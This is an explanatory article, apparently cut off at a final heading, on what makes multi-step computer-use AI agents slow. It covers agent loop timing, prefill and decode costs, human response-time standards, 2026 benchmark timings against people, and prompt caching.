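# How fast AI agents are getting, and when multi-step computer use might become near-real-time

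## What decides how long an AI agent takes?

An AI agent is software that runs a language model in a loop. The model, a program that reads text and pictures and writes text, chooses an action. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until the task ends. This is called computer use when the actions are clicks and keystrokes in ordinary programs and the results are pictures of the screen. Such an agent can look up a train on a website or tidy a spreadsheet without a special connection to either, because it works through the same windows and buttons as a person.

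Such agents have often been slow. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026), a study of 2025 agents, describes one that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic computer skills under 30 seconds. Nearly all of such a delay comes from waits that repeat on every pass through the agent's loop.

### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, uses the sample request of saving a picture of a cat to the desktop. The developer's program, which engineers call the harness, sends the model this request and a list of 17 actions it can choose from, such as left-clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, pausing and taking a screenshot. The model is not connected to the computer, so it replies with a few lines of structured text, which might specify a left click at a point 512 pixels across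 and 742 down, followed by a screenshot. The harness performs the click, captures the screen and sends the picture back. The model then chooses its next action, and the loop repeats until the model replies with only text for the user.

In each pass through the loop, called a step, the agent calls the model, carries out the actions the model returns, and takes a new screenshot. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Computer use*, describes the same loop.

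A step can hold more than one action. Claude may ask in one reply for the harness to click on a search box, type "pictures of cats" and take a screenshot, and the harness then runs these actions in order. This action batch saves time because the harness calls the model once instead of three times. But the model chooses the later actions without having seen the results of the earlier ones. If the click failed, the harness would type the text in the wrong place, so Anthropic tells developers to stop the batch at the failed action and let the model plan again.

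How much batching can save depends on the software. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, and grouped the actions a person could safely plan from a single view of the screen. Spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.2 actions in 4.5 groups, while tasks in the Chrome browser averaged 5.8 actions in 4.3 groups. Browser tasks allow less batching because one web page tends to be replaced by another during the task, while a spreadsheet mostly stays in view.

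Checking each step makes an agent more reliable but slower. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and evaluate the result before moving on.

### Inside a model call

Language models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Screenshots also use tokens. Each call to the model has two phases, which run at very different speeds.

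In *AI*, an overview of how trained models run, Gschwind explains that a model can process its whole input in parallel in a single pass. Engineers call this phase prefill. The time this takes sets the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. With an online service, the network journey and any queue for a free machine add to that delay. In the next phase, decode, the model writes one token at a time, using the input and every token it has written so far, so it can't start a token until it has finished the one before. Generation speed is the rate at which one user receives these tokens. It differs from a data centre's total output, which can be high even when a single user waits a long time.

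Both phases matter for an agent, for different reasons. Prefill matters because the model keeps no memory of its own between calls, so the harness has to supply the history each time. In the agents that Abhyankar and colleagues studied, the input at step ten included the screenshots from steps one to nine. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes one remedy, prompt caching, in which the harness only adds to the end of the history so that the model can reuse the computation it has already done on the beginning.

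Decode matters because the model writes so much. The command for a click is short: in one of the agents that Abhyankar and colleagues measured, a small helper model supplied the screen coordinates in 12 tokens every time. Most of the output is written reasoning about what to do. Many models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. Each reasoning token takes as long to generate as any other output token, even when the service hides the reasoning from the user.

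### Adding it up

The time from giving the instruction to the agent's stopping, or task time, is then a sum:

task time = sum over all steps of (time to first token + output tokens ÷ generation speed + environment time)

Environment time is the time a step spends outside the model, carrying out the click, waiting for the page to load and capturing the next screenshot. The formula is a simplification, because some agents make several model calls in a step, one to plan and another to check the plan, and each call adds its own wait and writing time. Detours, such as opening the wrong menu and backing out, also add steps that the task doesn't require.

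Suppose a task takes 20 steps. At each step, the agent waits 2 seconds for the first token, spends 3 seconds writing 150 tokens at 50 tokens per second, and waits 2.5 seconds for the environment. Each step takes 7.5 seconds, so the task takes 150 seconds.

| Change to the example | Steps | Seconds per step | Task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 150 s |
| Generation ten times faster | 20 | 2 + 0.3 + 2.5 = 4.8 | 96 s |
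| Generation instantaneous | 20 | 2 + 0 + 2.5 = 4.5 | 90 s |
| Half as many steps | 10 | 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 75 s |
| Half as many steps, and generation ten times faster | 10 | 2 + 0.3 + 2.5 = 4.8 | 48 s |

A tenfold gain in generation speed sounds dramatic and cuts the task by about a third. The reason is that writing took up only 3 of every 7.5 seconds, or 40 per cent, and no improvement in writing can save more than that 40 per cent. Computer engineers know the rule as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If a part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

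1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times faster. With p at 0.4 and s at 10 that gives 1.56, which turns 150 seconds into 96. However large s grows, the result never passes 1.67.

The law also implies that once one part has shrunk, the others make up most of the remaining time. After the first tenfold gain in writing speed, the agent in the example spends 0.3 seconds of each step writing and 2.5 seconds on the environment. A second tenfold gain would save only a little over 5 seconds from the entire task.

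How much a faster model would help depends on how many tokens the agent writes. If the same agent writes 600 tokens of reasoning before each action, each step comes to 750 tokens. Writing then takes 15 seconds of a 19.5-second step, and the task takes 390 seconds. Generating tokens ten times faster would cut that to 120 seconds.

Removing a step, by contrast, saves all three terms at once. OpenAI notes that in a task of 30 model requests, one extra second per request adds half a minute. The 75 seconds in the table applies if the ten removed steps were unnecessary. If the agent instead gets to ten steps by ordering the same twenty actions in pairs, the software still has to carry out all twenty. If pairing saves none of the environment time, each step takes 10 seconds and the task takes 100.

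### How long people will wait

Whether 150 or 48 seconds is fast depends on the comparison. Engineers have long used two standards, how long a person will wait for a computer and how long a person needs to do the work.

The waiting limits go back to Miller (1968), *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*. Robert Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM, considered seventeen situations at a computer terminal and gave a tolerable delay for most of them. He wrote that a keypress should be acknowledged within 0.1 seconds, and the first lines of a new page should appear within one second. In conversational exchanges, replies should come within about two seconds. If a response takes more than 15 seconds, the system should let the user do something else in the meantime.

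Miller reasoned that someone in the middle of a task holds a goal and some details in short-term memory, and can forget them during a wait. From this Miller drew two conclusions that bear on agents. First, a person's mental efficiency drops suddenly once a wait passes a certain point, rather than declining smoothly, so for some tasks a ten-second wait may be no better than a one-minute wait. Second, people wait much more willingly after finishing a chunk of work than in the middle of one. Miller thought a designer who had just completed an idea would wait a minute or two for the machine to catch up.

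Most software designers know a simpler version, the three limits that Nielsen has long promoted and restates in *Time Scales of UX* (2024). If a result appears within 0.1 seconds, users feel that they caused it themselves. Within one second, they notice the delay but keep their train of thought. At about ten seconds, their attention drifts, and they need time to get back into the task afterwards. Nielsen also says that most AI systems at the time missed the one-second limit.

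Miller called his own figures "best calculated guesses" and asked for proper studies. An author who traced the citations for the Web Performance Calendar, a yearly series of articles on website speed, found that Nielsen had essentially taken his limits from Miller. Some experiments do support the limits. Shneiderman reviewed the research in 1984 and found that frequent users preferred responses of under a second for most tasks and got more done as responses grew quicker, though they made more errors when the computer answered too fast or too slowly. The 0.1-second limit looks a little generous, because in a 2017 experiment discussed in another Web Performance Calendar article, the shortest mouse delay people could notice ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds and averaged 65. These doubts matter little for judging agents, because a limit that is wrong by a factor of two still separates half a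 second from 7.5 seconds.

### How long people take

The keystroke-level model, which Card, Moran and Newell set out in the early 1980s, estimates how long the work itself takes. It breaks a routine computer task into small acts, gives each a standard time and adds them up. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) recommends 1.1 seconds to point at something with the mouse, 0.2 to click, 0.4 to move a hand between mouse and keyboard, 0.28 per keystroke for an average typist, and 1.2 for each moment of routine thought, such as finding an icon or recalling a file name. Any time spent waiting for the software is added to the total.

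Kieras works through the example of deleting a file by dragging it to the trash. An experienced user takes 5.9 seconds, which covers two moments of thought, three pointing movements, and a press and release of the button. A newcomer stops to check everything, needs seven moments of thought, and takes about 12 seconds. (Kieras prints 12.6, but his values add up to 11.9.) So "as fast as a person" can mean two speeds that differ by a factor of about two, and the experienced user's speed is the stricter standard.

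Under the model, a practised person takes 2.5 seconds to think, point and click, so 20 such actions take 50 seconds, compared with 150 for the invented agent. The gap nearly disappears for the batch from Anthropic's guide, a click on the search box followed by typing "pictures of cats". The person needs about 7.4 seconds to think, point, click, move a hand to the keyboard and type the 16 characters. The agent does it all in one step of 7.5 seconds, if the harness enters the text quickly. Agents fall behind people mostly on strings of small clicks with a look at the screen between them, and much less where there is a lot to type.

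These totals slightly understate how long a person would take, because they leave out the time pages take to load, which the agent's environment time includes. They also assume that the person knows what to do and makes no mistakes.

### Three levels of near-real-time

An agent is near-real-time if it is fast enough that the person who gave the instruction does not need to switch to another task while waiting. This definition covers three levels, and an agent can reach one while missing another.

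At the action level, the agent responds within about a second for each action. This is Nielsen's middle limit, and it matters when a person works alongside the agent, watching and correcting each move. An agent that writes 150 tokens per step at 300 tokens per second takes half a second to write them, which leaves half a second to read the input, click and capture the screen. In the invented example, each of the three terms exceeds one second, so no single improvement would bring that agent within the limit.

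The task-level standard is easier to meet. The agent has to finish the whole job in the time a practised person would need, so individual steps can be slow if there are few of them. The 20-step agent that halves its steps and writes ten times faster takes 48 seconds, against the person's 50, although each step still lasts almost five seconds. Fifty seconds is well past the point where attention drifts, so someone who delegates the task may well look away. Miller's remark about finished chunks suggests why that could be tolerable, since the wait comes after the person has finished a piece of work by giving a complete instruction. However, a person who looks away loses the chance to step in.

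The live-screen level is the hardest, and its deadlines depend on what is happening on the screen rather than on the person's patience. Video calls, games and the last seconds of an auction change whether or not the agent acts, and a message can pop up over the button it was about to press. The agent sees only still screenshots, so it misses anything that happens between them. In the invented example, its click lands at least 5 seconds after the screenshot that prompted it (2 for the first token and 3 for the writing), and by then the button may have gone. The closest case in Miller's list is drawing on a screen with a light pen, where the line may trail the hand by no more than 0.1 seconds. Few live screens require responses that fast, but the agent still has to meet each deadline, so a good average speed isn't enough. On an ordinary task it can make up for one slow step with several quick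 ones, but a bid that arrives a second after an auction closes fails however fast the earlier steps were.

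## How long do agents take now, compared with people?

The fastest agents of 2026 are slower than people at jobs that take a few seconds, about as fast at jobs that take a minute or two, and several times faster at jobs that take an hour or more. But these times aren't a straightforward comparison, because agents often fail to finish the long jobs and many of the people had never used the software before.

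Timing an agent fairly is hard because the harness can matter as much as the model. *Agent Alpha* (2026) compares two agents on OSWorld that both used GPT-5 mini and took eight or nine steps per task. Agent S3 averaged 313 seconds per task and succeeded on 54 per cent of tasks. Agent Alpha, which explores alternative actions before committing to one, averaged 1,117 seconds and succeeded on 64 per cent. If the machines differ as well, nobody can tell why one agent was slower than another.

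### A shared stopwatch

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, September 2026) was designed to remove these differences. It runs every agent on an identical virtual machine, a simulated desktop computer in a data centre. Timing starts when the agent receives its instruction and stops when the agent ends the task or reaches a limit. It excludes booting the machine, opening the task's files, starting the agent and grading the result. The system also records environment time separately, so delays caused by the desktop aren't attributed to the model.

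Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether software carried out the model's clicks and keystrokes correctly, and found that it often did not. One common tool typed ">" instead of "<", and one harness scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down. Such faults make an agent take extra steps to undo mistakes that its model didn't make. They corrected the faults they found before taking any timings.

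Running a whole benchmark takes a long time and can cost thousands of dollars, so the researchers timed agents on samples. They first removed 74 of OSWorld's 369 tasks because at least one of three reviewers thought they depended on live websites, which can change or block visitors between tests. From the other 295, they picked 50 on which earlier agents' scores followed much the same pattern as on the full set. To check whether this method would work for a new agent, they left out one agent at a time, picked the tasks using only the others, and compared the omitted agent's result on the sample with its result on all 295.

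The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The sample's average time was less accurate, off by 31 seconds for a typical agent. That would be a large error for an agent that takes 90 seconds, though most of the agents in the check were much slower than the current leaders. Aggarwal and colleagues used the same method to choose 52 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a newer and much longer test.

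### The fastest agents

They ran 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort on the OSWorld sample and 21 on OSWorld 2.0. The table shows the main combinations on the frontier, meaning that no other combination is both faster and higher-scoring, along with a few slower agents for comparison. Scores are averages that include partial credit. "xhigh" and "max" are the highest effort settings of their models.

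| Test | Agent (reasoning effort) | Partial score | Mean task time | On the time frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna (low) | 61.8% | 74 s | Yes |
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 5 (low) | 87.6% | 86 s | Yes |
| OSWorld | GPT-6 Astra (low) | 90.8% | 90 s | Yes |
| OSWorld | GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | 91.6% | 127 s | Yes |
| OSWorld | Kimi K3 (max) | 89.6% | 444 s | No |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 67.2% | 828 s | Yes |
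| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra (high) | 75.0% | 914 s | Yes |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | 76.9% | 1,237 s | Yes |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 (low) | 52.1% | 1,386 s | No |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Kimi K3 (max) | 28.5% | 4,825 s | No |

The top scores on OSWorld are too close to rank. With 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, so Claude Opus 5 and the best Astra setting are two tasks apart. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra (low) five times, its score varied by about 1.8 points between runs, more than the 0.8-point gap between it and Astra (xhigh). Its average time varied by only 2 seconds.

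The differences in time are much larger than that. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matches Astra (high) on OSWorld at 89.6 per cent but takes 4.4 times as long (444 seconds against 101). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) ties with Astra (xhigh) on both score and time, at less than a sixth of the cost.

On OSWorld 2.0, every combination on the time frontier is a setting of Astra. At high effort, Astra takes 914 seconds, or just over 15 minutes. Low-scoring agents can also be slow. Kimi K3 at its highest setting spent 80 minutes on the average task and earned 28.5 per cent of the credit.

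### How long people took

In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) timed people on each of the original tasks. The participants were computer science students with basic software skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the programs before. Their median time was 112 seconds, though some tasks took 900 seconds or more, and they got 72 per cent of the tasks right. Astra's 90 seconds at low effort is a little under that median, and its score is higher.

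The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) are much longer than those in the original test. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must follow a written guide, trace the purchases through an email account and a bank's website, fill in an old-fashioned web form, and change course when a new email arrives halfway through. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work, and that 70 per cent of the tasks take more than an hour. They describe some of these figures as "expected" times, so they are probably less reliable than the stopwatch times for the original test. Still, Astra (high) takes less than a sixth of that median time on average, and no plausible error in the estimate would close the gap.

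Much smaller jobs give the opposite result. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on single web page controls, with tasks such as moving a slider, choosing a date, or filtering one table that sits between two lookalikes. Its 2,910 tasks cover 97 kinds of control. One person did every task twice, and the researchers kept the shorter attempt at each, which took 4.8 seconds and 2.7 steps on average. Seven models then tried the tasks, and most of the models used four different interfaces. The researchers compared each agent's time with the person's on the tasks that the agent had solved.

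Their fastest agent averaged 14.2 seconds, 3.7 times as long as the person. It ran on GPT-5.4 mini and was helped by screenshots with a number printed on each thing it could click. (In their full results, a Google model that could read a text description of the page had a slightly lower ratio of 3.6.) With plain screenshots, as is normal for computer use, GPT-5.4 mini took 3.9 times as long as the person. The slowest agent, GPT-5 mini with plain screenshots, averaged 71.8 seconds, or 21.5 times as long. On a harder set of 912 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 took 67 seconds and the person took 7.

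| Kind of task | Person | Fast agent | Agent's time ÷ person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control on a web page (ComponentBench) | 3.9 s, mean | 14.2 s, mean (GPT-5.4 mini) | 3.7 |
| Short desktop task (OSWorld) | 112 s, median | 90 s, mean (GPT-6 Astra, low) | 0.8 |
| Long workflow (OSWorld 2.0) | about 1.6 hours, median | 914 s, mean (GPT-6 Astra, high) | 0.16 |

The rows use different models, and the ones in ComponentBench are older than Astra, so some of the improvement down the table may come from the model rather than the length of the task. But the model can't explain all of it, because Astra (low) averages about 15 seconds per step on OSWorld. Unless its steps are far quicker on easy tasks, a single step would take it longer than the person needed for an entire ComponentBench task.

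### Why agents gain on longer tasks

The person in ComponentBench took less than 2 seconds per step. Agents that could read the page's structure or see numbered controls typically needed no more steps than the person did, but still took at least 3.6 times as long. So on small tasks the delay comes from how long each step lasts, and with only two or three steps, an agent has no chance to make up the time. Most of each step is spent on model calls, which took up 75 to 94 per cent of the time in the agents that Abhyankar and colleagues measured.

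Longer tasks give an agent more chances to save time. Astra (low) groups an average of 19 actions per OSWorld task into about 6 steps, which cuts its time per action from 15 seconds to under 5. It can also find shortcuts. In one spreadsheet task, it took 97 seconds to tidy a column of film titles when it worked through successive rows with separate formulas, but only 40 seconds in another run when it filled all 28 cells with one formula.

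People take longer per step as tasks get more complex. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 226 tasks modelled on office software. On simple tasks, people averaged 10.7 seconds and 5.6 steps, or about 1.9 seconds per step. On complex ones, such as copying records from one program to another, they averaged 149 seconds and 41.4 steps, or about 3.6 seconds per step.

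Cristescu and colleagues compared the number of steps agents and people took, rather than the time. Agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on the simple tasks, and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on the complex ones. The figures for complex tasks are less reliable because the agents completed only 9 to 19 per cent of them. The agents dated from 2025, and three were versions of a product from UiPath, the automation company where the researchers work.

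Clicking is a small part of a task that takes over an hour. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task when taking one action at a time. A practised person who takes 2.5 seconds to think, point and click could get through 318 such actions in about 13 minutes, leaving more than 80 minutes of the median task. The comparison is rough, since one command from an agent can replace many clicks, but much of the remaining time presumably goes on reading, looking for information, and working out what to do.

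Agents can read faster than people because prefill lets a model take in a whole page of text at once. They can also save time by avoiding the screen and instead writing code, editing files directly or using software connections meant for programs. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 put 78 per cent of its effort into these methods.

### Mean against median, newcomer against expert

The OSWorld comparison is unfair to the agent because it sets the agent's mean against a human median, and a few very slow tasks raise a mean much more than a median. With so many human times at 900 seconds or more, the students' mean must have been well above 112 seconds. Aggarwal and colleagues also plot each agent's median time beside the human one, which is a fairer comparison. But the agents' times come from 50 tasks and the students' from all 369, so nobody has yet timed the current agents and a group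 of people on the same OSWorld tasks.

The students' inexperience has the opposite effect, and probably a larger one. Someone who followed Abhyankar and colleagues' shortest routes at 2.5 seconds per action would need about 33 seconds for an average spreadsheet task and 15 for a browser task, plus any time for typing and loading pages. If Astra's time on an ordinary spreadsheet task is close to its 90-second average, Astra still takes two or three times as long as an expert. On short desktop tasks, then, agents have caught up with newcomers but don't yet meet the task-level standard, which is a practised person's time.

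ComponentBench has the opposite bias, because its human times are the better of two attempts by someone who may have done the same task just before. That person was not unusual, though, since two other people repeated 278 of the tasks and the number of actions differed by only about 5 per cent from one person to another. A bigger weakness is that the same agent's average time could shift by up to 11 seconds between runs, so the exact ratios may change if the test is repeated. The ratios also leave out every task that an agent failed, and agents fail at some movements that people find trivial. Agents resized a table column successfully only 24 per cent of the time, although the person needed just one or two movements to do it.

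### Fast but unfinished

The average times in *cua-speedrun* include failed attempts, so an agent can look fast by giving up early. This matters little for the leaders on OSWorld, where Astra (low) completes 87.2 per cent of tasks in full and earns 90.8 per cent with partial credit. The students' median time also appears to include their wrong answers.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, charts only the tasks on which an agent passes every check, and OSWorld 2.0 scores are much lower by that measure. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in Yuan and colleagues' tests, had a partial score of 54.8 per cent but completed 20.6 per cent of tasks. Astra is stronger, having fully completed 13 of Aggarwal and colleagues' 52 tasks at all four effort settings, so its completion rate is at least a quarter. It averaged 817 seconds on those 13 tasks at high effort, so its speed does not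 come from abandoning work.

A person who receives an unfinished expense claim still has to find out what is wrong with it, and no benchmark clock counts that time. A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose someone waits t minutes for the agent and spends c minutes checking the result. If the result is wrong, they do the whole job by hand in h minutes. If the agent finishes properly with probability q, the expected total is

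t + c + (1 − q) × h

and handing the task over saves time only if q × h is greater than t + c.

On OSWorld 2.0, a person takes about 96 minutes per task, while an agent takes about 15 and completes at least a quarter of the tasks. Delegating therefore spares the person at least 24 minutes of work per task on average, and it saves time overall if checking takes less than 9 minutes. On the original OSWorld, a newcomer takes 112 seconds, while Astra takes 90 and completes 87 per cent of the tasks, which leaves the person about 8 seconds for checking.

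The calculation underrates the agent by treating nearly finished work as worthless, when a claim with one wrong field may take only a minute to repair. But it also assumes that agents finish long and short tasks equally often, which makes them look more useful than they are. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. They completed none of the tasks that would take a person more than 163 minutes, which would save the most time if finished.

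## Why do the model's calls take up so much of the time?

Model calls took up nearly all of the task time for agents in 2025, partly because the model reread the whole history at every step. Agents can now avoid most of that rereading, and recent timings suggest that the model spends more time writing than reading.

### Where the 2025 agents spent their time

The most detailed timings come from *OSWorld-Human*, which Abhyankar and colleagues posted in June 2025 and revised for MLSys 2026, a machine learning systems conference. They timed two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. Both agents are now old. They completed 41 and 49 per cent of OSWorld and often needed many minutes for a task, whereas GPT-6 Astra at low effort averages about 90 seconds in tests by Aggarwal and colleagues.

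Agent S2 splits each step among several model calls. A large model reads the screenshot and writes a plan, and a much smaller model finds the screen coordinates of the button or field the plan mentions. After the harness clicks there and takes a new screenshot, the large model checks whether the action worked. GTA1 drafts several plans at each step and makes another call to judge which is best.

For GTA1, planning took 74.6 per cent of the time and judging another 22.5 per cent. Screenshots and actions took about 1 per cent, so a computer that responded instantly would have saved almost no time. For Agent S2, planning and reflection took from 75 per cent of the time on tasks in a video player to 94 per cent in an image editor. Finding coordinates took only 3 to 6 per cent, because the small model that does it reads a single screenshot and writes very little.

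A typical step took 20 to 30 seconds, according to Abhyankar and colleagues. At that pace, an agent that spent 12 minutes double-spacing two paragraphs would have taken 24 to 36 steps. A person would finish the whole job in about the time of one step. In another task, Agent S2 successfully created a login account with access to a single folder, but it used all 50 of its permitted steps and took more than 40 minutes.

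### Steps that weren't needed

To find out how many of these steps were necessary, the researchers compared the agents' actions with sequences of actions that two graduate students had written for all 369 tasks. The students often worked from the forum answers and tutorials on which the tasks were based. Their sequences could include keyboard shortcuts but generally not scripts, since an ordinary user wouldn't write one. The students then carried out every sequence on the test machine to confirm that it passed the task's automatic check.

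Abhyankar and colleagues scored 16 agents against these sequences and concluded that the best ones take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The first version of the study gave 1.4 to 2.7. The agents hadn't become worse in the meantime. The revised figure comes from a score that also penalises failure:

score = average of (success × human steps ÷ agent steps) × (1 − average steps in failed tasks ÷ step limit)

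A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Agent S2 succeeded on 41.4 per cent of tasks but scored only 15.6 per cent when every action in the human route counted as a step, and 9.6 per cent when each group of actions counted as one. Its success rate was 2.7 times the first score and 4.3 times the second.

The first version kept the penalty separate, and without it Agent S2 scored 28.2 and 17.4 per cent. Its failed attempts used about 44 per cent of the step limit on average, and reducing those scores by 44 per cent gives 15.8 and 9.7, almost exactly the revised figures. So when Agent S2 succeeded, it took roughly 1.5 times as many steps as the person if the person's actions are counted singly, or 2.4 times as many if they are counted in groups. The higher ratios are a fair measure of wasted effort overall, but they overstate how many extra steps the successful attempts took.

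Failed attempts wasted far more. Among tasks that failed after 50 or more steps, agents spent 66 per cent of the steps in loops. In the researchers' example, the agent plans to open a blue folder, clicks in the wrong place, correctly notes that the click missed, and then plans to open the blue folder again. The small model that picks the coordinates receives only the current screenshot, so it has no record of the miss and can easily pick the same wrong point. An extra reflection call makes every step longer, and here it didn't stop the agent from repeating its mistake.

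### A history that grows with every step

Steps also get slower as a task goes on, because the model has to reread a growing history that includes the agent's screenshots, plans and reflections. In Abhyankar and colleagues' timings, late steps took up to three times as long as early ones.

The total amount of reading therefore grows much faster than the number of steps. Suppose an agent starts with b tokens of instructions and adds s tokens to the history at each step. If the model rereads everything each time, then over n steps it reads

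n × b + s × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) puts a screenshot at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so 2,000 tokens per step is a reasonable figure once the text is included. With 5,000 tokens of instructions, a 10-step task involves reading 160,000 tokens and a 50-step task 2.8 million. Five times as many steps means 17.5 times as much reading.

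In this example, the last of the 50 calls has 15 times as much input as the first. Abhyankar and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown, probably because parts of each call, such as sending data over the network and generating the output, don't depend on the length of the history. But even a threefold slowdown makes looping worse than it looks from the step counts, because an agent that gets stuck late in a task repeats its slowest steps.

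Giving the model more information about each screen also adds to the history. Abhyankar and colleagues tried supplementing screenshots with the accessibility tree, a text description of a window's contents used by screen readers for blind people. Producing the tree took 3 to 26 seconds, and it could add thousands of tokens to each step. It was worth having in an image-editing task, where the agent needed 17 steps instead of 49, but in a spreadsheet task the agent went from 14 steps to the limit of 50. Most of the tasks took longer with the tree, but the researchers tried only one task per program, so the results can't show which programs benefit in general.

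### How long reading takes

The delay from a long history depends on how quickly the model can read it. In 2026, Epoch AI measured the time to first token of several commercial models on inputs of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. The researchers filled the prompts with text from old books, turned reasoning off and asked for the single word "OK", so nearly all of the delay came from reading the input and from the service itself. They also put a different number near the start of each prompt, so the service could reuse its work on earlier requests for only roughly the first 2,050 tokens.

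They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

time to first token = α + βx + γx²

Here x is the input length in millions of tokens, and the times are in seconds. The constant α covers delays that don't depend on length, β is the time added per million tokens, and γ measures how sharply the curve bends upward. The standard design of language models would produce such a bend, because the model compares each token with every token before it. Doubling the input therefore roughly quadruples the comparisons.

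For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026, the fitted values are 0.59, 11.57 and 10.42:

- At 50,000 tokens: 0.59 + 11.57 × 0.05 + 10.42 × 0.05² = 1.2 seconds
- At 850,000 tokens: 0.59 + 11.57 × 0.85 + 10.42 × 0.85² = 18.0 seconds

The longer input has 17 times as many tokens but takes about 29 times as long to read, excluding the constant 0.59 seconds for things like network delay.

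| Model | 50,000 tokens | 850,000 tokens | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.9 s | 11.2 s | Bends upward |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 s | 18.0 s | Bends upward |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 s | 27.3 s | Bends upward |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.3 s | 15.1 s | Bends upward, less sharply |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 s | 11.5 s | Close to a straight line |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.8 s | 20.2 s | Probably close to straight, but noisy |

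The contrast between the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5 is well supported, because Epoch AI tried three ways of handling random delays in the service and got curves of the same shape each time. The result for Opus 5 is less certain, because its measurements varied so much that its curve could bend as sharply as Terra's. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic's models rely less on comparing every token with every other, which is plausible, but Anthropic hasn't published the design.

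Opus 5's times follow a straight line, but it is still slower than GPT-5.6 Sol at both lengths in the table. The bend in GPT-5.6 Sol's curve matters little for most computer use, since histories rarely get long enough. At 150,000 tokens, which is about 75 steps of the invented agent, the model takes 2.6 seconds, and the bend accounts for only 0.2 of them. Speed at shorter lengths matters more to an agent. GPT-6.1 Sol is 2.3 seconds faster than GPT-6 Sol at 850,000 tokens but a second slower at 50,000, and an agent with a short history loses that second at every step.

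### Reading the history only once

Epoch AI deliberately prevented prompt caching, the shortcut that agents rely on most, in its test. When a model reads a token, it calculates numbers that it uses again when processing later tokens. The cache saves those numbers, so if the next request begins with exactly the same text and images, the model processes only what is new.

For the invented 50-step agent, caching cuts the reading from 2.8 million tokens to 105,000, because the model reads each token only once. If the agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Epoch AI's curve also holds for inputs shorter than 50,000 tokens, where the tests began, the agent spends about 64 seconds waiting for first tokens without caching. Around 30 seconds come from the constant delay of 0.59 seconds per call, and the other 34 from reading. Perfect caching would cut the reading time to just over one second but would not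 reduce the 30 seconds of constant delay.

Real savings are smaller but follow the same pattern. In OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201*, an engineer ran a series of prompts 2,300 times and compared requests with and without a cached beginning. With caching, the first token arrived 7 per cent sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67 per cent sooner for those above 150,000. Sol's curve implies that perfect caching would save 77 per cent at 150,000 tokens, so the two sources roughly agree.

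An independent test found smaller gains. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran research agents that searched the web, each with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions. With the best caching method for each of four models, the first token arrived 6 to 31 per cent sooner. Caching the whole conversation made one model, GPT-4o, 8.8 per cent slower, probably because saving search results took time and the agents reused little of what they saved. Lumer and colleagues therefore advise developers to cache only the fixed instructions.

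OpenAI gives nearly the opposite advice in its current guide, which says that reusing the growing history can save more than caching the initial instructions alone. This advice fits computer use better, because an agent that adds 2,000 tokens per step has more history than instructions after a few steps, whereas Lumer and colleagues' instructions were large compared with the conversations that followed. Claude's cache can save its work at four places, and Anthropic likewise recommends using one for the instructions and three for the most recent results.

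Caching is easy to break because the beginning of a request has to match an earlier one exactly. If a harness puts the current time at the top of its instructions, the model has to process everything after it again on every call. InfoQ (2026) reported that a bug in an early version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made requests miss the cache by changing the order of some tools between requests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switching models partway through a task also causes a cache miss, according to the company's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*.

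A cached history may also be unavailable. OpenAI's service stores it on individual machines, so a request sent to a different machine may have to be processed from the start. By default, the company promises to keep the history for only 30 minutes after its last use. That is long enough between steps, but may be too short if the agent has to wait for its user to answer a question. Developers can shorten the wait at the first step by having OpenAI's newer models process the instructions and tool descriptions before the user asks for anything.

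### Shortening the history

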